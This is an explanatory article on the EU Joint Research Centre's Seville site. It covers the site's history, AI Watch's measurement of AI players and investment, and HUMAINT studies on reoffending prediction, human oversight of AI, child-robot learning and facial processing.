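# The Joint Research Centre in Seville and EU research on AI and algorithmic transparency

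## How Seville came to host EU research on digital technology

The Joint Research Centre (JRC) is the European Commission department that does scientific research to inform EU policy. It has sites in several countries, and the one in Seville, in southern Spain, does much of its research on artificial intelligence and on the algorithms of online platforms. More than 400 people work there, according to the JRC's *First net-zero emissions building of the European Commission* (2024). Researchers in Seville ran AI Watch, which tracked AI across Europe from 2018 to 2022. The HUMAINT team studies how AI affects people. Since April 2023 the site has also housed much of the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT), which gives technical support to the officials who police the largest online platforms.

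This work matters because the Commission proposes the EU's laws on digital technology and enforces some of them itself. Both jobs require people who can read a technical paper or test an algorithm, and the Commission employs a good share of them in Seville.

The JRC supplies data, models, experiments and advice. It has no regulatory power of its own and cannot make laws or impose fines. The Commission proposes legislation, and the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, adopt it. If a very large platform breaks the EU's rules, DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, prepares the case, and the Commission decides on the penalty.

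The Joint Research Centre (JRC) began in nuclear research. Article 8 of the Euratom Treaty, the founding treaty on atomic energy, required the Commission to create it and is still its legal basis. About 2,000 scientists work at its six sites in five countries (Boucher, 2022). The Spanish government's *Montero defends scientific backing for EU policies* (La Moncloa, 2025) lists the sites as Brussels and Geel in Belgium, Ispra in Italy, Karlsruhe in Germany, Petten in the Netherlands, and Seville.

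The JRC describes its evidence as independent. Its researchers do not work for a company or a national government, but they work for the Commission, whose policies they often study. In its advertisement for a new Seville site director, *Publication of a vacancy for the function of Director JRC.B* (2026), the JRC asked for both scientific excellence and work "in close alignment with the Commission priorities".

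### A forecasting institute moves to Spain

The Seville site began as the Institute for Prospective Technological Studies (IPTS), a JRC institute that studied the links between technology, economy and society. The institute was at Ispra in northern Italy when the Commission decided to move it. The Commission gave its reasons in *Commission selects Seville for the Institute for Prospective Technological Studies*, a notice on CORDIS, its public database of EU research. Spain's government was taking a growing interest in technology forecasting, wanted closer involvement in the JRC's work, and offered to provide the premises. The notice does not compare Seville with other cities.

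Spain had a building to offer in Seville, which had hosted the 1992 World Expo on the island of La Cartuja. The showground became a science and technology park in 1993. On 15 April 1994, Antonio Ruberti, the European commissioner for research, and Elias Fereres, Spain's secretary of state for universities and research, signed the agreement that brought the institute to Seville, as CORDIS's *The Joint Research Centre's Institute for Prospective Technological Studies established in Seville* records.

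Spain gave the Commission generous terms, which the Spanish parliament's gazette, the Boletín Oficial de las Cortes Generales, printed in full as *Acuerdo entre la Comunidad Europea y la Comunidad Europea de la Energía* (1994). Spain leased the Commission part of the second floor of the World Trade Center Expo building for one ecu a year (the ecu was the accounting unit that preceded the euro). The agreement was to run for 99 years. Spain paid for premises and infrastructure, while the European budget covered staff and research. The first offices covered about 1,000 square metres, with 1,800 to follow. The two sides planned for roughly 35 staff, with 15 to 20 running an observatory of science and technology and about 18 working on strategic studies.

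The Seville site, the JRC's fifth, opened on 1 September 1994, according to the Joint Research Centre's annual report (1995). The institute then spent most of the last quarter of the year moving from Ispra (CORDIS, *Institute for Prospective Technological Studies*).

### How the institute worked

In 1995 Edith Cresson, Ruberti's successor as research commissioner, gave the IPTS three tasks: to constantly monitor new technology, to research technology, employment and competitiveness, and to carry out studies that other Commission departments or the European Parliament requested (Joint Research Centre, 1997).

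The European Science and Technology Observatory, a network of fourteen European organisations, collected and sorted news of scientific developments. Staff in Seville analysed this news, looked for developments that might need action at European level, and passed their conclusions to policymakers through working papers, workshops and a monthly journal, the *IPTS Report*. The journal appeared in four languages and had a print run of nearly 6,000 copies an issue.

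Requests from other Commission departments shaped much of the rest of the institute's work. In 1996 it had four formal agreements to support other departments, and a later profile, WBC-RTI.info's *EC Joint Research Centre*, describes such requests as the main source of its work. Digital technology was a small part of the work at first. Topics of the 1994 studies included fuel cells, carbon dioxide storage and plastics recycling, and the contents page of the 1997 report has only one entry under information and communication technologies, on the "multimedia information society".

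In 1996 the institute set up a bureau on industrial pollution for the Commission's environment department. The department handled the policy and specialists in Seville did the technical work. ECAT now works with DG CONNECT in much the same way.

The institute also practised foresight, the structured study of possible futures. In 2000 it completed what European Sources Online (2000) calls the first foresight exercise at EU level, which described a Europe of high-tech industries competing on know-how and quality. In 2004 the institute ran a workshop in Seville on new foresight methods for the Commission and the US National Science Foundation. Fiedeler (2004) counted about 100 participants, most of them from Europe and the United States and none from Asia.

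### Early studies of a digital society

The institute's digital work grew once it had a unit for it. LSE's *IPTS (Institute for Prospective Technological Studies, Joint Research Centre, European Commission, Seville)*, a profile from a research network the institute had joined, lists the new unit's four subjects as knowledge tools, electronic business, sustainability, and how people come to accept information technology at home and in daily life. The IPTS also coordinated the network's research on "ubiquitous computing", meaning computers built into ordinary surroundings.

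One of IPTS's better-known digital studies was about a closely related idea, ambient intelligence. *Scenarios for Ambient Intelligence in 2010* (2001), written for a group of outside experts who advised the Commission on information technology, described a world in which everyday objects would recognise people and respond to them. With the help of experts, the researchers wrote four short stories about daily life in 2010, then worked out which technologies and social conditions each story would need. In one, a man's "digital me" answers his phone calls in an imitation of his voice. They concluded that the public would accept such systems only if ordinary people could control them and had an off switch within reach.

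The second example is *Envisioning Digital Europe 2030* (2010), listed in The Dialogue's index of futures studies under Yves Punie, Clara Centeno and nine colleagues. It examined how governments might use digital technology to make policy. It described four possible futures, which depended on how open and transparent society became and how fully governments adopted tools such as data modelling and simulation. In "open governance", society is open and governments make full use of the tools. In "Leviathan governance", governments also use them fully, but society is closed. Governments make little use of the tools in the other two futures. Companies are in charge in "privatised governance", while citizens organise their own services in "self-service governance".

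Both studies presented scenarios rather than forecasts, so it would be a mistake to judge them on how accurately they predicted events. Scenarios can show policymakers what to prepare for, but finding out how a working system behaves or how many people it affects requires measurements, experiments and access to real systems. Later work in Seville took this empirical approach.

### What happened to the IPTS

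The IPTS ceased to be a separate institute in 2016. On 25 May that year, the Commission reorganised the JRC, spreading its institutes' work across new directorates, and the Seville institute took the JRC's name. These decisions appear in the preamble to a new agreement with Spain, published in the Boletín Oficial de las Cortes Generales as *Acuerdo entre la Unión Europea y la Comunidad Europea de la Energía* (2026).

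Much carried over, and the staff stayed in the Expo building. Centeno and Punie, who worked on the 2030 scenarios, later wrote a report on digital skills. EconPapers, an online catalogue of economics research, still uses the code "ipt" for the old IPTS report series, which includes a 2024 issue of ECAT's newsletter. Reference documents on industrial pollution still come out, alongside studies of algorithmic management, the use of software to direct and monitor workers. The series also includes a paper on ports in Senegal, so its contents don't reliably show what Seville specialises in.

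Researchers in Seville also continued to combine economics, social science and technical knowledge to answer questions from other departments. This continuity is harder to document than a series code, but it is probably more important.

### The site today

Most people at the site do not work on AI. A FedScoop reporter who visited in late 2024 described the site as the JRC's second-largest and found that 35 of its several hundred people worked full-time for ECAT (*Europe's fight for AI transparency faces staff and pacing challenges*). Economists in a fiscal policy unit model how taxes and benefits affect households, and the unit advertised for a recruit to this work in 2025 (Joint Research Centre, *Economic Analyst*). Another unit studies the development of cities and regions.

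Seville also has digital teams, including HUMAINT, ECAT and a Digital Economy Unit, for which the Joint Research Centre (2023) was recruiting. The unit's subjects include online platforms, digital skills and the modernisation of public services, and in 2023 it belonged to a directorate for digital transformation and data.

JRC directorates can span several locations. The director of the Seville site also heads the directorate for a "fair and sustainable economy", whose seven units are divided between Seville, Brussels and Ispra. ECAT also has staff in all three places, and the DG CONNECT officials it supports work mainly in Brussels. A report on AI published under the JRC's name may therefore involve little or no work done in Seville.

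Spain and the Commission both plan to keep the site. In June 2025 they signed a 75-year agreement to replace the one from 1994. The Commission is building its own premises on La Cartuja, due to open in late 2027. Once staff have moved in, Spain will pay €750,000 a year, adjusted for inflation. The agreement also protects all documents and data in the Commission's possession from search or seizure, which is useful because some staff at the site work on confidential investigations. Spain's digital ministry has a separate arrangement with the JRC to obtain research on digital transformation, and its minister spoke of closer cooperation on algorithmic transparency during a visit reported in La Moncloa's *4th UN International Conference on Financing for Development* (2025).

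### The two laws behind the current work

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU law on online intermediaries, such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. It came into force in November 2022. Its strictest duties apply to very large online platforms and search engines, which are services that the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess and reduce the risks their services create, including "systemic risks", which are broad harms such as the spread of illegal content or damage to minors' wellbeing. The risks often come from a recommender system, the algorithm that chooses and orders what each user sees. The Commission needs some way of checking whether companies have assessed and reduced these risks properly.

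The AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems by level of risk. It bans a few uses and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" ones, for example in hiring or law enforcement. Some other systems only have to meet transparency rules, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, and most face no new obligations. Separate rules apply to providers of general-purpose models, which are large models that can do many tasks and that other companies build products on. The Commission's AI Office supervises those providers, while national authorities handle most of the rest.

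## Monitoring AI across Europe: AI Watch and its successor

The Commission published its first AI strategy in April 2018. It wanted to strengthen Europe's AI industry, prepare for social and economic change, set up an ethical and legal framework, and raise public and private investment in AI to €20 billion a year. In December 2018 the Commission and the member states added a Coordinated Plan, which encouraged every country to write its own AI strategy by the end of 2019.

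Nobody had a reliable way to check progress on any of this. Statistics on digital industries were often incomplete and hard to compare between countries, as the Joint Research Centre (JRC) explains in its introduction to AI Watch. A footnote in the plan's annex assigned the JRC to monitor AI and build indexes for policymakers.

*AI Watch 2019 Activity Report* (Desruelle, Delipetrev and colleagues, 2020) credits two DG CONNECT officials, Juha Heikkilä and Cécile Huet, with proposing an AI observatory in 2018. The JRC's Digital Economy Unit ran AI Watch and did most of the research, while DG CONNECT officials worked with it on individual studies. A steering group of national representatives gave advice and checked the information about their own countries. The IPTS had also monitored new technology for the Commission, but AI Watch could search far larger databases.

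### Deciding what counts as AI

The researchers needed a definition of AI before they could count anything. In *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Samoili, López Cobo and colleagues (2020) compared 55 documents written between 1955 and 2019 (29 policy and institutional reports, 23 research publications and 3 market reports). Many of the definitions compared machines with human intelligence, which is hard to define or measure. Still, four features kept coming up: an AI system perceives its environment, processes information, makes decisions and pursues set goals.

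They started from a definition by the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of 52 people from universities, industry and civil society. The group defined AI systems as human-designed software, sometimes with hardware, that takes in data about its surroundings, interprets the data and chooses the best action towards a complex goal.

That wording is not useful for searching a patent database, so the team turned it into a taxonomy and a list of keywords. The taxonomy's core domains are reasoning, planning, learning, communication and perception. It also covers robotics, automated vehicles, AI services, and the ethics and philosophy of AI. For the keywords, the researchers collected frequent terms from AI journals and company descriptions. To find terms that experts might have missed, they also ran a topic model, a statistical method that groups words that tend to appear together.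 Outside specialists then reviewed the list.

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, needed a simpler definition for its 2021 survey of companies, so it started from the shorter one in the 2018 strategy. Its draft question named technologies that a manager could recognise, such as speech recognition and machine learning. AI Watch's count of organisations that develop or sell AI therefore can't replace Eurostat's count of companies that use it.

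After the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, the Joint Research Centre added the Act's legal definition of AI to the second edition of its report, *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence 2.0*.

### Mapping the world's AI players

The team used the keywords to search for "players", meaning firms, research institutes and government bodies active in AI. Players could be firms whose main business was AI, or any organisation that had presented a paper at a leading AI or robotics conference or applied for an AI patent. The Joint Research Centre's *AI Techno-Economic Segment Analysis* describes the first map, which covered 2009 to 2018 and contained about 34,000 players drawn from nearly 58,000 documents.

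The next map extended the period to 2020 and covered 44,600 players, 94% of them firms. The United States had 31%, China 26% and the EU 13%, or 5,932 players, according to the Joint Research Centre's *EU in the global Artificial Intelligence landscape*. The EU came third by number of players, but eighth among the ten leading countries and regions by players per billion euros of GDP. Israel came first on that measure, with about seven times the EU's figure.

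These rankings mix different kinds of organisation. Most American and European firms on the map sold AI products or services but had no AI patents. Most Chinese firms were in other businesses, such as manufacturing, and were included because they had applied for an AI patent. A start-up with a handful of staff counts as one player, and so does a large manufacturer with one AI patent.

The count also depends heavily on what researchers count as AI. Giuditta De Prato, one of the researchers behind the map, showed in a 2019 presentation that an early version began with 46,183 players and ended with 29,049. The treatment of EU-funded research made an even larger difference. The worldwide comparison left it out because organisations in most other countries cannot apply for the money. Adding organisations that appeared only in EU-funded AI projects brought in another 5,402 players and almost doubled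 the EU total. Autonomous robotics rose from 7% to 24% of the EU's AI activity.

The researchers' data don't show, as they concluded, that EU funding plays a crucial role in the size of Europe's AI sector. They counted every participant in a funded project as an AI player, so more funding was bound to produce more players. To measure the effect of the money, they would have needed to know what these organisations would have done without it. Only 8% of the participants had any other activity recorded in the worldwide data, and the researchers acknowledged that they had not tested whether funding led to later work on AI.

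The map is still useful for comparing countries over the same period, as long as readers keep its entry rules in mind. But it is now old. The European Commission warns on its *AI Watch* page, last revised in May 2026, that the dashboard data date from 2020, before generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) reached a wide public.

### The AI Watch Index

The team brought its results together in the *AI Watch Index*. Lopez-Cobo, Righi and colleagues (2021) looked for indicators that would allow comparisons between countries and over time, and the finished index came out in March 2022. It covered the global landscape, industry, technology, research and development, and societal aspects. The societal indicators included the number of university places on courses with AI content.

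The Joint Research Centre's announcement of the *AI Watch Index* (2022) placed the United States and China well ahead overall, with the EU relatively strong in several specialised areas. Trade in industrial robots and the creation of new robotics companies were both developing well in the EU. A separate database, the AIcollaboratory, tracked technical progress by recording AI systems' scores on standard tests. The HUMAINT team used it in its study of AI and occupations.

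### Reviewing national strategies

AI Watch published its first review of national AI strategies in February 2020. The researchers sorted each government's plans into five areas: education and skills, moving research to market, cooperation, regulation, and infrastructure. They took the information from documents that member states had published and confirmed, and added entries from a policy database that the Commission runs with the OECD. The OECD also published the results on its AI policy site.

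A minister in one country can use such a review to learn what another country plans to do about, say, AI training for workers. It is weaker evidence of what governments have done, since they supplied and approved the information themselves. The European Court of Auditors (2024), which audits the EU's spending, found that four member states still had no AI strategy, years after the deadline. The European Commission paid for the newest review, an OECD report on how member states have carried out the Coordinated Plan, and announced it in *New OECD-EC Report*.

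### Estimating investment

The €20 billion target made investment the most politically sensitive number that AI Watch produced. Companies rarely publish what they spend on AI, so the researchers worked downwards from national statistics. They took total spending in a category, such as software or research, and multiplied it by an estimate of AI's share:

AI investment = the sum, over all categories, of (total spending × AI's share of that spending)

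The categories covered much more than AI software. The researchers argued that a company also has to train staff, buy equipment and reorganise its work before it gains much from AI, and they counted part of that spending. They estimated AI's share from indirect measures such as patents and publications. If 5% of a country's patents concern AI, for example, the method can treat 5% of its research spending as AI spending.

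Evas, Sipinen and colleagues (2022), in *AI Watch*, estimated that the EU invested between €12.7 billion and €16 billion in 2020, or 63% to 80% of its target. The lower figure comes from averaging AI's share over a longer period. Skills accounted for 34% of the higher figure, research and development for 30%, data and equipment for 29%, and other intangible assets such as design for the rest. Three of the report's six authors worked at DG CONNECT, the department responsible for AI policy, so its officials helped to estimate the EU's progress towards its own target.

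The Joint Research Centre's *AI Watch* report on 2019 put that year's growth at 39% and projected investment of €22.4 billion by 2025. A year later the team raised the growth figure to between 43% and 51%, which lifted the projection for 2025 to more than €30 billion.

The newest estimate is far higher, at €257 billion for 2023, within a range of €220 billion to €294 billion. It comes from *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* (Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues, 2025), which built on the JRC's method as part of a joint project of the OECD and the Commission.

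| Source | Year measured | Countries | Estimated AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desruelle and colleagues | 2018 | EU28, including the UK | €7.0–8.4 billion |
| Joint Research Centre | 2019 | EU27 | €7.9–9 billion |
| Evas and colleagues | 2020 | EU27 | €12.7–16 billion |
| Fonteneau and colleagues | 2023 | EU27 | €220–294 billion |

Much of the gap between the last two rows probably comes from how the two teams estimated AI's share, so the gap is not a reliable measure of growth. Spending on AI data and equipment is under €5 billion in one row and €95 billion in the other, three years later. For hardware, software and telecommunications equipment, Fonteneau and colleagues divided a country's AI patents by its patents in information and communication technology. The result averaged 28%. It reached 133% in one country, which was possible because they had identified the two groups of patents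 separately. Applied without a cap, a share above 100% would mean that the country spent more on AI equipment than on all equipment. Countries with no AI patents got an estimate of zero in the same categories.

The OECD's *What gets measured gets managed* treats the €20 billion target as largely met in 2023. But the Commission set the target before AI Watch had worked out how to measure it, so whether it was met depends on how investment is measured. The OECD is more cautious in *Measuring AI investment*, where it labels the method experimental.

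Some comparisons hold under both methods. Private companies account for about two thirds of investment in the 2020 estimate and nearly three quarters in the one for 2023. Germany and France are among the biggest investors in both, and Ireland is at or near the top per person. This agreement suggests that the rankings are more reliable than the totals, although it is not independent confirmation, because the two teams share much of their approach. Trends are also more reliable when they are measured with a single method. The OECD's own series, which leaves out pay for specialists and teachers, shows modest growth until 2019 and much faster growth afterwards.

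Evas and colleagues attributed the slower growth in 2020 to the COVID-19 pandemic. This is plausible, but their method cannot separate the pandemic's effect from the effects of other events that year.

A more accurate total for AI investment would require better records. The Brussels Times' *EU is lagging behind US and China in investments in artificial intelligence* reported that the EU's auditors found the monitoring of this investment was not systematic. Two years later, Open Future's *From Frameworks to Factories* (2026) found that a basic reason is that the EU has no consistent way to label AI spending across its budgets and funds.

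### Finding AI in public services

Very little was known in 2019 about how governments used AI. AI Watch researchers searched public information, collected 230 cases from EU member states, and sorted the cases by technology, purpose and policy area. They described the collection as preliminary and published it in July 2020. A larger study of AI in the public sector followed in 2022.

The inventory shows the variety of AI uses that public bodies were trying, but not how common AI was, because a government that publicises its projects will appear more active than one that does not. An office that used an algorithm without disclosing it would not appear at all. The researchers also proposed a framework for judging whether the systems helped or harmed the public, which a list of projects cannot show.

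Their plans for tracking AI in business had similar limits. They intended to question the same panels of companies periodically, with help from trade associations and the Italian region of Lombardy, and said they were not aiming for statistically robust results.

### After AI Watch

AI Watch ended in 2022. By then the JRC's research on AI had spread well beyond monitoring, and in 2025 the JRC launched the Scientific AI Hub as a single point of access to it. The Hub covers AI in science, healthcare and public administration, as well as AI's risks and its responsible adoption, according to the Joint Research Centre's *About AI Watch*. It still tracks the spread of AI with methods from AI Watch, and the Joint Research Centre's *AI uptake* page lists education and research among the sectors tracked.

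The JRC published its *Generative AI Outlook Report* on 13 June 2025. It covers the technology's likely effects on areas such as healthcare, education, cybersecurity and the creative industries, and relates them to existing EU law, including the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission's Joint Research Centre adopted the generative Artificial Intelligence outlook report* lists misinformation, bias, disruption to jobs and loss of privacy among the risks the report examines. As a broad assessment of a technology, the report is closer to the old IPTS studies than to AI Watch's counts.

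In the same week the Seville site hosted a workshop on AI in science with the Commission's research department, which was drafting a strategy on the subject. An online consultation had just closed with almost 600 responses. Participants in the workshop wanted Europe to keep more of its top researchers, make scientific data easier to use and reduce duplication between countries (EU Reporter, *Second AI4Science workshop*, 2025). Some also worried that generative AI would damage the credibility of research. The strategy came out later that year and set up RAISE, a virtual institute that pools AI resources for scientists. According to EU Reporter, RAISE is the centrepiece of the strategy. Pooling resources fits the participants' wish for less duplication, although the Commission had other sources of advice.

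Work on public services has moved from counting projects towards helping governments run them. *Advancing AI adoption in EU public administrations* (Tangi, Rodriguez Müller and colleagues, 2026) looked at future directions for AI in government. In March 2026 the JRC helped run a workshop where officials from 16 member states compared experiences and asked for practical guidance and stronger skills (Interoperable Europe, *New EU reports mark one year of the AI Continent Action Plan*, 2026).

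### Where the work appears in EU policy

In *What is the role of science in the EU AI policy approach?* (2026), the Joint Research Centre says its comparisons of national strategies informed major EU policies and the strategies of several member states, but it gives no examples of specific decisions that changed as a result.

The Coordinated Plan of 2018 named AI Watch as a monitor before AI Watch had published anything. In October 2025 the European Commission cited the generative AI outlook report in the first footnote of its *Apply AI Strategy*, a plan for getting more businesses and public bodies to use AI. The footnote offers the report as one example of the evidence, so it doesn't show that the report altered any measure in the strategy.

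The later use of the investment method is easier to trace. The OECD and the Commission's AI Office adapted it for their 2025 estimate and used AI Watch's figures on university places to work out how many AI specialists each country had. No JRC researcher was among the authors. Under an agreement with the Commission, the OECD has also taken on reviews of national strategies and of AI use in agriculture, health, manufacturing and mobility, so much of AI Watch's old work now happens outside Seville.

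The Commission plans to use the new investment figures in an AI Observatory, which will monitor AI's spread and effects. The Commission will then propose a new target for public and private investment based on that monitoring, according to *European Commission Publishes Apply AI Strategy to Accelerate Sectoral AI Adoption* (2025), a summary by the law firm Covington. The Observatory was due in the second quarter of 2026, and on 19 May the European Commission (2026) still described it as upcoming.

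## Experiments and technical studies of AI's effects on people: the HUMAINT team

The HUMAINT team (short for "human behaviour and machine intelligence") studies how people such as judges, children and bank employees behave when an AI system is involved. This takes a different kind of research from that of AI Watch, which counted the organisations that work on AI.

HUMAINT began in late 2017 as a three-year project of the JRC's Centre for Advanced Studies, which brings in outside researchers to work on new policy problems. It was to run in Seville, according to Universitat Pompeu Fabra's *Emilia Gómez will lead the JRC project HUMAINT*. Gómez, who led the project, came from the university's music technology group in Barcelona, where HUMAINT held its founding workshop on 5 and 6 March 2018. Neuroscientists, computer scientists and people from companies such as Telefónica and the music service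 Pandora took part. According to the university's *HUMAINT, project led by Emilia Gómez at the JRC*, they were to plan research on how algorithms affect people's thinking and decisions, and on what evaluation and regulation this would require. The organisers also wanted to recruit a community of outside collaborators.

By 2020 the plan had become a list of policy questions, which Gómez presented to an academic audience in *Assessing the impact of AI on human behaviour*. They included how AI can affect human decisions, such as those about offenders, how social robots affect children's development, and how AI will change jobs. The list also covered medicine and recommender systems' influence on opinion and culture. In *HUMAINT*, Gomez Gutierrez, Charisi and colleagues (2021) described a team that combined behavioural studies with machine learning and statistics, and published its data and code.

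The project continued beyond its original three years. The European Commission's *Human behaviour and machine intelligence (HUMAINT)* now describes a well-established team that also develops methods for trustworthy AI and contributes to EU policy. Gómez still led the team in December 2025.

### Predicting reoffending in Catalonia

Courts and prison services in many countries use scoring systems to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. In *Why Machine Learning May Lead to Unfairness* (2019), Tolan, Miron and colleagues asked whether machine learning would predict reoffending better than an existing method, and whether it would treat groups equally.

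The researchers had records of 4,753 people who finished a sentence in Catalonia's juvenile justice system in 2010, for offences committed between the ages of 12 and 17. For 855 of them, professionals had filled in SAVRY, a structured assessment of the risk of violence. The assessor rates 24 risk factors, such as past violence, as low, moderate or high, checks for six protective factors, and then makes an overall judgement. The researchers trained seven kinds of algorithm to predict who would reoffend by the end of 2015, and compared the results with SAVRY for those 855 people.

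They measured accuracy as the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen reoffender a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Guessing would score 0.5. The SAVRY total scored 0.64 and the professionals' overall judgement 0.66. The best algorithm scored 0.71 when it had the SAVRY ratings and basic facts such as age, sex, nationality and criminal record. With the basic facts alone, the best score was 0.70, so the expensive SAVRY assessments made the algorithms only slightly more accurate.

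However, among people who did not reoffend, the algorithms wrongly labelled foreigners as high-risk almost twice as often as Spaniards. The SAVRY total treated foreigners as a whole more evenly, but it also put young people from the Maghreb, in north-west Africa, at a disadvantage.

Much of the problem comes from the recorded reoffending rates, which were 46% for foreigners and 32% for Spaniards. Suppose a hypothetical predictor is applied to 100 people from each group. It seems even-handed because, in both groups, it finds half of the people who will reoffend and half of its high-risk labels are correct.

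| | Foreigners | Spaniards |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 46 | 32 |
| Will not reoffend | 54 | 68 |
| Correct high-risk labels | 23 | 16 |
| False high-risk labels | 23 | 16 |
| Share of non-reoffenders with a false label | 43% | 24% |

A foreigner who will stay out of trouble is 1.8 times as likely as a Spaniard to get a false label. The general formula is:

false-label rate = r / (1 − r) × (1 − c) / c × s

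Here r is the group's reoffending rate, c is the share of high-risk labels that are correct, and s is the share of reoffenders who are labelled high-risk. If c and s are the same for both groups, the ratio between the groups depends only on their reoffending rates. A better predictor would make fewer mistakes, but the ratio would stay at 1.8 as long as any high-risk labels were false.

If a designer changed the predictor so that it wrongly labelled a quarter of non-reoffenders in each group as high-risk, and still found half of the reoffenders, a high-risk label would be correct for 63% of the foreigners who got one and 48% of the Spaniards. The same label would then indicate a different risk of reoffending in each group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that such fairness criteria cannot all hold at once when reoffending rates differ between groups.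 Someone therefore has to make a moral and legal choice between them.

Removing nationality from the algorithm's inputs doesn't solve this, because other information can stand in for it. Algorithms given only SAVRY data, without nationality or sex, still disadvantaged the Maghrebi group. The reoffending rates may also be distorted, because Tolan and colleagues counted rearrests, and a group that the police watch more closely will appear to reoffend more.

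The exact size of the gap in Catalonia is uncertain. The 855 assessed people had a higher risk of violence than the rest, and the study's error bars, which come from 50 repeated runs of the algorithms, show how stable the algorithms were but not how much the results might change with a different set of young people. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) used 4,652 of the Catalan records with a new model and found so much uncertainty for small groups that reliable statements about fairness were nearly impossible. The conflict between fairness criteria follows from arithmetic, so it doesn't depend on the sample.

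### Can a human overseer correct the machine?

A common response to biased algorithms is to leave the final decision to a person. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including many used for hiring and lending.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination by AI systems. In their experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some recommendations came from a system designed to be fair and others from a generic system that discriminated. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic system. The fair system reduced gender bias in the decisions but not bias by nationality.

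This experiment is stronger evidence about human behaviour than the Catalan study, which compared predictions but did not observe anyone using them. The sample is large, and the participants did this kind of work for a living. However, the experiment covers only two professions in two countries, and a real bank might train its staff or check their decisions afterwards. The European Commission (2025) presents the experiment as the work of its EU Policy Lab, but the authors include Vicky Charisi and Marina Escobar-Planas, both members of HUMAINT in 2021.

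### Children and a helpful robot

Charisi had earlier led an experiment on whether a child learns more from a robot that helps at every turn or from one that waits for the child to ask. For *Child-Robot Collaborative Problem-Solving and the Importance of Child's Voluntary Interaction*, Charisi, Gomez and colleagues (2020) worked with 20 children aged 6 to 11 at a school summer camp in Spain.

The children played the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With *d* discs the shortest solution takes 2^*d* − 1 moves, so three discs need 7 moves and five need 31. The researchers scored each attempt by dividing the number of extra moves by the number of moves in the shortest solution, so lower scores were better. A child who took 14 moves with three discs would score 1.

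Each child had four sessions over a week. They were alone in the first and last, and with Haru, a small tabletop robot, in the middle two. With ten children, the robot took alternate turns and suggested the best next move. The other ten could ask it for a suggestion whenever they liked.

The turn-taking children did very well while the robot was there, with average scores between 0.12 and 0.43 depending on the number of discs. Once they were alone, their averages rose to between 1.59 and 3.52. The children who had asked for help only when they wanted it averaged between 0.6 and 2.55 in the last session, a statistically significant difference between the groups (p = 0.038). A plausible explanation is that the children who chose when to ask for help had explored the puzzle for themselves, while the turn-taking children had followed instructions.

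This is a nice result, but the evidence for it is weak. Six of the ten children in the ask-for-help group had missed the first session, so it is hard to check whether the two groups started out equally good at the puzzle. The children also chose how many discs to play with. The final comparison used only 20 attempts, and with six discs the turn-taking children did better. Across both groups, the improvement from the first session to the last was not statistically significant (p = 0.286). Charisi and colleagues presented the study as exploratory and planned a larger one.

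The robot in the 2020 study of child-robot collaboration was also simple. A hidden operator controlled it, and it communicated with lights, sounds and movements. Robots can now use a language model to make up stories with a child, as in *Fostering children's creativity through LLM-driven storytelling with a social robot*. Children may ask a talking robot for help more often, or trust it more, so the 2020 result may not apply to these robots. In one newer study, the robot still needed a human operator because speech recognition worked poorly on children's voices.

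### Which jobs are exposed to AI?

Experiments of this kind cannot cover a whole labour market. *Measuring the occupational impact of AI* (Tolan, Pesole and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a model to rank 119 occupations by their exposure to AI research.

AI researchers test their systems on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems such as recognising objects in photographs. Hardly any job consists of solving such problems, so the team linked jobs to benchmarks through 14 cognitive abilities, including visual processing, planning and communication.

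They first used two worker surveys and an American database of occupations to estimate how much each job involves 59 tasks. Six annotators then decided which abilities each task could not be done without. Writing emails, for example, needs language comprehension and communication. AI specialists did the same for 328 benchmarks. To see where AI research was most active, the team counted how often documents in a large archive of AI news and papers mentioned each benchmark. The last step combined the two sides:

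exposure of a job = the sum, over all 14 abilities, of (the ability's importance in the job × AI research activity on that ability)

Doctors, teachers and office clerks had higher AI exposure scores than cleaners, waiters and shop assistants. Better-paid jobs also tended to have higher scores. Most of the exposure came through abilities for handling ideas, such as comprehension and searching for information, and very little through abilities for dealing with people.

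A high score does not mean that a job will disappear. Tolan and colleagues thought AI was more likely to change the work of a doctor than to replace it, and they left out costs, regulation and demand, which all affect whether an employer adopts a technology. The score also measures how much attention researchers gave to a problem, and they may spend years on one without solving it. It correlated only loosely (below 0.5) with three other published measures of exposure.

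The research data end in 2018, before chatbots reached the public. The team found almost no benchmark activity on social interaction, and they expected workers with strong people skills to gain. That conclusion most needs retesting, since people now use AI for conversation and advice. Researchers can now observe such use directly. *Working with AI* (2025) draws on people's conversations with AI and separates what the user was trying to do from what the AI did. It also estimates how well the AI performed, which a count of research papers cannot show.

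### Faces, risk levels and the AI Act

The team's work on facial processing is more closely tied to legislation. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, with rules that depend on what a system is for. Engineers usually study a technique, such as recognising facial expressions, without any particular use in mind. In *The landscape of facial processing applications*, Hupont, Tolan and colleagues (2022) tried to connect these techniques to the uses that determine which rules apply.

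They searched ten years of research and found 37,194 papers on facial processing, of which only 211 described a concrete application. From these papers and the products of 183 companies, they compiled a list of 60 uses. Twenty were for identifying people and 18 for recognising emotions. The others included sorting people by traits such as age, counting crowds and making deepfakes.

The researchers then gave each use a risk level under the proposal, and the same technique could have different levels depending on its use. Reading customers' emotions to test how they like a product would only require telling them that the system was doing so. Reading emotions in a job interview could be high-risk, and so could detecting a drowsy driver if the system was a safety component of the car. Live face identification in public spaces was high-risk in general and prohibited for the police, with exceptions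 such as searching for a missing child.

They also compared the proposal with technical practice. The proposal required training data to be free of errors, but more than half of the labels in one widely used collection of celebrity faces were wrong. A newer, automatically cleaned collection of 42 million images could still contain up to 4.2 million mistakes.

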